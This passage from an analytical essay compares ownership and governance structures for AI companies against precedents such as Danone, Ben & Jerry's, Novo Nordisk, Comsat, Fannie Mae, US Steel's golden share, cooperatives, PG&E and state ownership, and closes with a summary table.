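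The evaluators are also a smaller concession than slowing down, which Anthropic apparently won't do alone. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its models help build the next ones. Amodei's later pledge, in November, to pace development sounds stronger. Delaying a finished model that a competitor was about to match would be better evidence of a change.

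OpenAI has added safeguards since July, but the attack and the investigations that followed explain them well enough without the letter.

In September, two months after Aguilar and Bracy had called for a pause, OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing, which gave EyesOnOpenAI part of what it wanted. The coalition had asked for a delay until the company disclosed more about its governance, but OpenAI reportedly delayed for safety reasons. There is no public sign that the SEC ordered the delay or that the letter influenced it. Internal messages might show otherwise, but outsiders saw OpenAI's messages from 2023 only because Musk's lawsuit brought them into court.

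## How other ownership structures compare

Public pressure can embarrass the people who run an AI company but leaves them in charge. A different kind of owner might keep the company's promise without pressure, or be easier for the public to replace. Foundations, governments and customers own large companies in other industries, and several of those companies have had to choose between a public mission and money.

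### Structure and conduct at three AI companies

In her November 2026 study for the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes large technology companies, Lévesque examined whether the legal structures of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic affected their conduct. She concluded that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest.

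She attributes this to the high cost of building AI, which forces the companies to keep raising money. Even Anthropic, with revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. In *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the study, Lévesque (2026) predicted that stock market listings would further weaken the incentive to put mission above profit, but also give activist shareholders new opportunities.

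Safety grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, give her some support. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic received a C+ and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, so companies with three different structures got almost the same grade. Meta and xAI are both ordinary corporations controlled by their founders, but Meta came fourth and xAI seventh. The people in charge may matter more than the legal form.

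Three cases can't separate the influence of a company's structure from that of its founders, because founders choose the structure. If Anthropic behaved more cautiously than Alphabet, the trust might be the cause, or cautious founders might have created the trust and would have behaved cautiously without it. The three companies also compete for customers, researchers and chips, so a structure that fails under this pressure might work in a less competitive industry. No one can know how OpenAI would have behaved if it had been an ordinary corporation from the start.

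One dispute in early 2026 came closer to a fair comparison, because the Pentagon made much the same demand of several companies. It would contract only with those that accepted "any lawful use" of their models, according to Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow domestic surveillance or weapons beyond human control, and on 27 February the government designated it a security risk, which blocked it from Pentagon contracts. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reported that OpenAI and others quickly stepped in, though OpenAI said its contract kept similar limits. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a former employee recalls asking many people, including senior figures known for their concern about AI ethics and safety, to help preserve the laboratory's commitment not to support killer robots, and says nearly all of them declined.

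Anthropic's refusal is an exception to Lévesque's finding, since the company gave up revenue and risked a wider blacklist. The refusal may also have won it goodwill among customers and staff, so the long-term effect on the company is uncertain. But OpenAI is a PBC too, so that legal form alone can't explain why the two companies acted differently. There is also no public evidence that Anthropic's trust forced the decision.

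### Danone's mission and its chief executive

The case of Danone, the French yogurt and bottled-water company, tested whether a corporate mission could withstand impatient investors. In June 2020 its shareholders voted by more than 99% to make it an *entreprise à mission*, a French legal status similar to a PBC. Its chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, told them they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman.

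French law is stricter than Delaware's in two ways. An independent outsider must check at least every two years whether the company is meeting its mission, and anyone with a legitimate interest can go to court if it isn't. But if an AI company broke its promise, the court could only order it to stop calling itself a mission-driven company.

Danone's shares fell by about a quarter in 2020 as the pandemic hurt its sales of bottled water, while its rival Nestlé did much better. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, campaigned for new leadership. In March 2021, nine months after Faber won the shareholder vote, the board removed him.

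The company kept its mission, and the investors complained mainly about weak results, so they did not simply abolish the public purpose they had voted for. A chief executive who performs badly shouldn't keep his job just because he talks about society. Still, Bluebell argued that Faber had struck the wrong balance between returns and sustainability. The shareholders had approved a mission without sacrificing anything or deciding how much profit they would give up for it.

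### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Ben & Jerry's tried to use a contract to protect its mission from its owner. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand's integrity. Nine of the eleven directors chose one another. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

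The arrangement survived for two decades, and the board claims that it stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008. The conflict became public in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract because the board objected to sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. Several US states sold their Unilever securities in response. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently.

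Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call this "double trouble" because the directors harmed investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted. They describe OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman the same way. Critics usually worry that mission guardians will do too little, but Fried and Reiter make a good case that they can also do too much. Because guardians answer to no one, nothing forces them to notice when acting on principle is about to backfire.

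But the history also supports the opposite lesson. Unilever defeated the directors by using its control of the chief executive, the staff and the money. The directors would have got their way if they had also controlled the license. Fried and Reiter note that Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value during the conflict. The boycott explains only part of that loss, because Unilever also made an unpopular failed bid for GSK's consumer health business in those years. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

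The two sides also disagreed about what the mission was. Fried and Reiter argue that a boycott fell outside the company's historical priorities, such as sustainable farming, and that the mission was "nonpartisan" under its charter. The directors could reply that the same charter referred to eliminating injustice in "international communities".

Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. By January, Magnum had removed Ben & Jerry's independent directors, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*. Magnum said they had become ineligible, some because of term limits and others for alleged misconduct. Marrow reported in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that the foundation, which gives away money from the company, joined the board's lawsuit after Magnum stopped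 funding it. Magnum said it remained committed to funding the foundation.

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of the suit, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Claims about corporate control and some financial obligations survived. Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new directors to the independent board and signaled that it would replace the foundation entirely. In *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), co-founder Ben Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. Unless the remaining claims succeed, the owner will have chosen the people who are supposed to challenge it.

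### Companies that belong to foundations

Foundation ownership has a much better record in Denmark. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drug company Novo Nordisk but holds about 77% of the votes. The brewer Carlsberg has a similar owner. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied such companies for three decades. He and his colleagues found that foundation-owned companies were several times as likely as others to survive for 40 years. These companies were about as profitable as their peers, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often, but tended to grow more slowly.

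Patient owners are a plausible explanation. A foundation has no heirs who want to sell their shares, and a hostile bidder can't buy its controlling votes. But founders may be more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already stable and profitable, which would make foundation ownership look better than it is.

Thomsen and Henry Hansmann, a Yale law professor, also found that Danish companies performed better when the foundation was more distant from the company's managers, for instance when different people sat on the two boards. OpenAI has copied the Danish model without this separation, since most of its Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

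None of these findings measures whether a company kept a promise that cost it money. Fried and Reiter argue that the Danish foundations rarely have to choose between keeping a promise and making money. The Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for medical research out of the company's profits, so its interests are roughly the same as other investors'. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey similarly needs profits to run a school. Bosch and Patagonia belong to mission-driven owners and have no outside investors, but a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars for chips can hardly raise that much without them.

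Novo Nordisk's recent history fits this argument. After the company lost ground to Eli Lilly in the obesity drug market and its shares fell by more than half, the foundation demanded a rapid overhaul of the board. Seven directors, including the chairman, left in November 2025, and the foundation's own chairman took over. A foundation can hold a company to account when it wants to, but this one did so over commercial performance.

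### Listed companies that Congress gave a mission

The US government has more than once given a publicly traded company a public mission and directors chosen by the president. Congress created Comsat in 1962 to build a worldwide satellite network. The company sold its shares in 1964, half to the public and half to telephone and telegraph companies. Each group elected six directors, and the president named three more with the Senate's consent.

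Comsat did what Congress wanted. It launched its first commercial satellite in 1965, and by 1969 the international consortium it managed covered the whole world. The three directors appointed by the president probably deserve little of the credit, because the other twelve could outvote them and the law gave them no veto. Comsat's mission was definite and promised to make money, and the Federal Communications Commission regulated its prices. The company later moved into businesses as far from satellites as professional basketball, and Lockheed Martin bought it in 2000 after Congress lifted the limits on its ownership.

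Fannie Mae shows a danger of the same design. In 1968, Congress turned the government's mortgage agency into a shareholder-owned company with a duty to keep money flowing to home buyers. For most of the following decades, the president appointed five of its eighteen directors. Investors assumed the government would rescue such an important company, so they lent to it at low interest rates. Its shareholders kept the profits from the loans it bought with that money.

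In 2006 Fannie Mae's regulator reported that executives had manipulated earnings to earn bonuses, and the company paid a $400 million penalty. The government took control of it in September 2008 and eventually put in about $120 billion. Some critics blame the company's mission, because the government had set it targets for lending to poorer households. Most members of the official inquiry into the financial crisis thought those targets had contributed only marginally, and that Fannie Mae had bought riskier mortgages mainly to win back market share and please investors.

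An AI company that the government considered too important to let fail might be in a similar position. Its shareholders would gain if its risks succeeded, and taxpayers would share the losses if they didn't. A few public directors would be a weak check on this risk-taking, especially if most of the board wanted growth.

### A golden share in US Steel

A government can also hold a veto over a company's decisions without owning the company. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, President Trump approved the deal on condition that the government received a golden share. The share carries no financial stake. It lets the government veto certain decisions, including changing the company's name, moving its headquarters and idling plants, according to Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026).

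Under the four-part test, a government veto over a list of company decisions is much stronger than a mission statement. Anyone can tell whether a plant has closed, the government can act immediately, and a veto stops the decision. For an AI company, the list could include publishing a powerful model's weights or selling control to a foreign buyer. But a veto can't make a company test its models well or share the gains from AGI.

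It is hard to tell how much the US Steel veto has achieved. Trump claimed to have stopped the company from closing operations at Granite City, Illinois. Its chief executive, David Burritt, denied this in CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company* and attributed a recent furnace restart there to higher demand. A year after the deal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was asked whether the government's golden share had influenced the company and answered "A little bit". In CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*, he indicated that the government hadn't needed to use it because the two sides mostly agreed.

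A veto can change a company's plans even if no one uses it, because managers won't propose what they expect the government to block. But the public can't easily see this influence. Lutnick described settling problems through short phone calls between Burritt and himself or the president. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* (2025) objected that the deal gives Trump personal power over the company's strategy. A president with such a veto over an AI laboratory could offer to approve a merger if the laboratory made its chatbot more flattering to him. It would be safer to give the veto to a commission that had to publish its reasons.

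### Cooperatives and regulated utilities

A cooperative belongs to its customers, workers or suppliers, who usually have one vote each however much they have invested. That removes the advantage that rich shareholders have in a listed company. But members often don't vote. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance found in 2016 that turnout was below 10% at most US electric cooperatives.

Pedernales Electric Cooperative in Texas, the largest in the country, shows that members can overlook misconduct by their leaders but can also act once they discover it. For years its directors controlled nominations so tightly that members had no real choice. Members sued in 2007 after learning how much the cooperative's leaders were paying themselves. The leaders left, contested elections began the next year, and a jury later convicted the former general manager over secret payments to his brother and a friend.

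If ChatGPT's users owned OpenAI in this way, they could remove directors who overcharged them or misused their data. But they might be less strict about dangers to other people, since they would also benefit from the drug-finding model. The problem with a cooperative of AI researchers would be its members' interest in profit. Fried and Reiter cite a Harvard Law Review note that calls employees with stock "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about the social mission.

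Regulation can protect outsiders without changing a company's owner, but it can also fail. The California utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) is a listed company, but a state commission sets its prices and safety rules, inspects its equipment and can fine it. On paper, PG&E passes all four parts of the test. In 2010, one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. Emails released in 2014 revealed improperly close contacts between the company and its regulators, and in 2015 the commission imposed a $1.6 billion penalty for the explosion. In 2018, a worn part on one of PG&E's power lines started a fire that killed 85 people. The company went bankrupt and pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

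Whitehead similarly points out in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that most of the banks that failed in the financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper. PG&E's regulators at least had a century of experience with power lines, but an AI regulator would have to write rules for dangers that experts don't yet know how to measure.

### Whether governments should own advanced AI

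Supporters of state ownership argue that decisions this important should belong to people whom voters can remove. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, ask why companies that gain from moving first should decide whether to pause. A government that owned an AI company could order it to wait, pay for safety work that earns nothing, and distribute the profits to citizens who own no stock.

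The Tennessee Valley Authority, an electricity company owned by the US government, shows how direct government control can be. In August 2020 President Trump dismissed its chairman over a plan to outsource technology jobs, and the company abandoned the plan within days. No shareholder vote described so far has worked as fast. But in 2025 Trump dismissed so many directors that the board couldn't make major decisions for months. State ownership also didn't prevent an accident in 2008, when one of the company's power plants spilled more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

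The greatest danger of state ownership is that it could give a government too much power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. A government that owned AI capable of doing their work would depend on them much less. It could also classify the evidence of any misuse, and its own prosecutors would have to decide whether to sue it. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse to help with domestic surveillance because it was a private company. If the government had owned it, the officials who wanted the surveillance could have replaced its managers.

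Private ownership is only a partial protection, because the government could still punish Anthropic for refusing and turn to its rivals. Private ownership also concentrates power. Elon Musk alone controls SpaceX, and voters cannot remove him. Whether state or private ownership is more dangerous depends mostly on whether courts and legislatures could restrain a president who controlled AGI. State ownership would be reckless in a country where they already fail to restrain the executive.

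Even where government ownership works well, a national government has no duty to benefit all of humanity. Joint ownership by many countries might help. Comsat's consortium is a precedent, but the United States began with about 61% of its votes.

Governments could instead buy part of a company. The United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 but agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it gained a financial interest but little control. The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) called government stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable". Half of Anthropic's outstanding shares would have cost about $650 billion at the closing price on its first day of trading, and the founders could still have outvoted the government.

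A public laboratory alongside the private ones would be cheaper and would concentrate less power. Public AI Network (2024) promotes publicly provided AI as "infrastructure for the common good", and Swiss public institutions released an open model called Apertus in 2025. Such models give people an alternative, but they don't stop a private company from releasing a dangerous one. Public efforts also start far behind in funding. Rahman (2025), in *Is Another AI Possible*, puts private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion and public spending at $5.3 billion.

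### The structures side by side

The table applies the four-part test to each structure, with a separate row for listed companies that have government-appointed directors.

| Structure | Standard | Information | Who can act | Consequence | Case and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listed company | Long-term value to shareholders | Audited accounts and material risks | Shareholders, unless founders outvote them | New directors, lawsuits, a lower share price | Alphabet: Google dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025 |
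| PBC, or the French equivalent | A broad public purpose | The board's own report; in France, an outside check too | Shareholders with enough stock; in France, anyone with a legitimate interest | Usually little; in France, loss of the label | Danone: kept its mission but removed its chief executive |
| Listed company with some government-appointed directors | A mission set by law | Reports to investors and a regulator | The whole board, where public directors are a minority | Depends on the regulator | Comsat: built its network. Fannie Mae: needed a rescue in 2008 |
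| Foundation-owned company | The foundation's purposes | Access through the board | The foundation and whoever supervises it | New directors | Novo Nordisk: the foundation overhauled the board over poor results |
| State-owned company | Whatever the government decides | Good for officials, variable for the public | The government | Direct orders and dismissals | Tennessee Valley Authority: dropped its outsourcing plan within days |
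| Company with a golden share | A list of specific decisions | What the company tells the government | The government | A veto | US Steel: some influence, but a disputed claim of a veto |
| Cooperative | Members' interests | Accounts and meetings, if open to members | Members, with one vote each | New directors | Pedernales: members forced out leaders who had served themselves |
| Regulated utility | Detailed rules | Inspections and compulsory reports | The regulator and prosecutors | Fines, orders and criminal charges | PG&E: heavy penalties after one disaster didn't prevent another |
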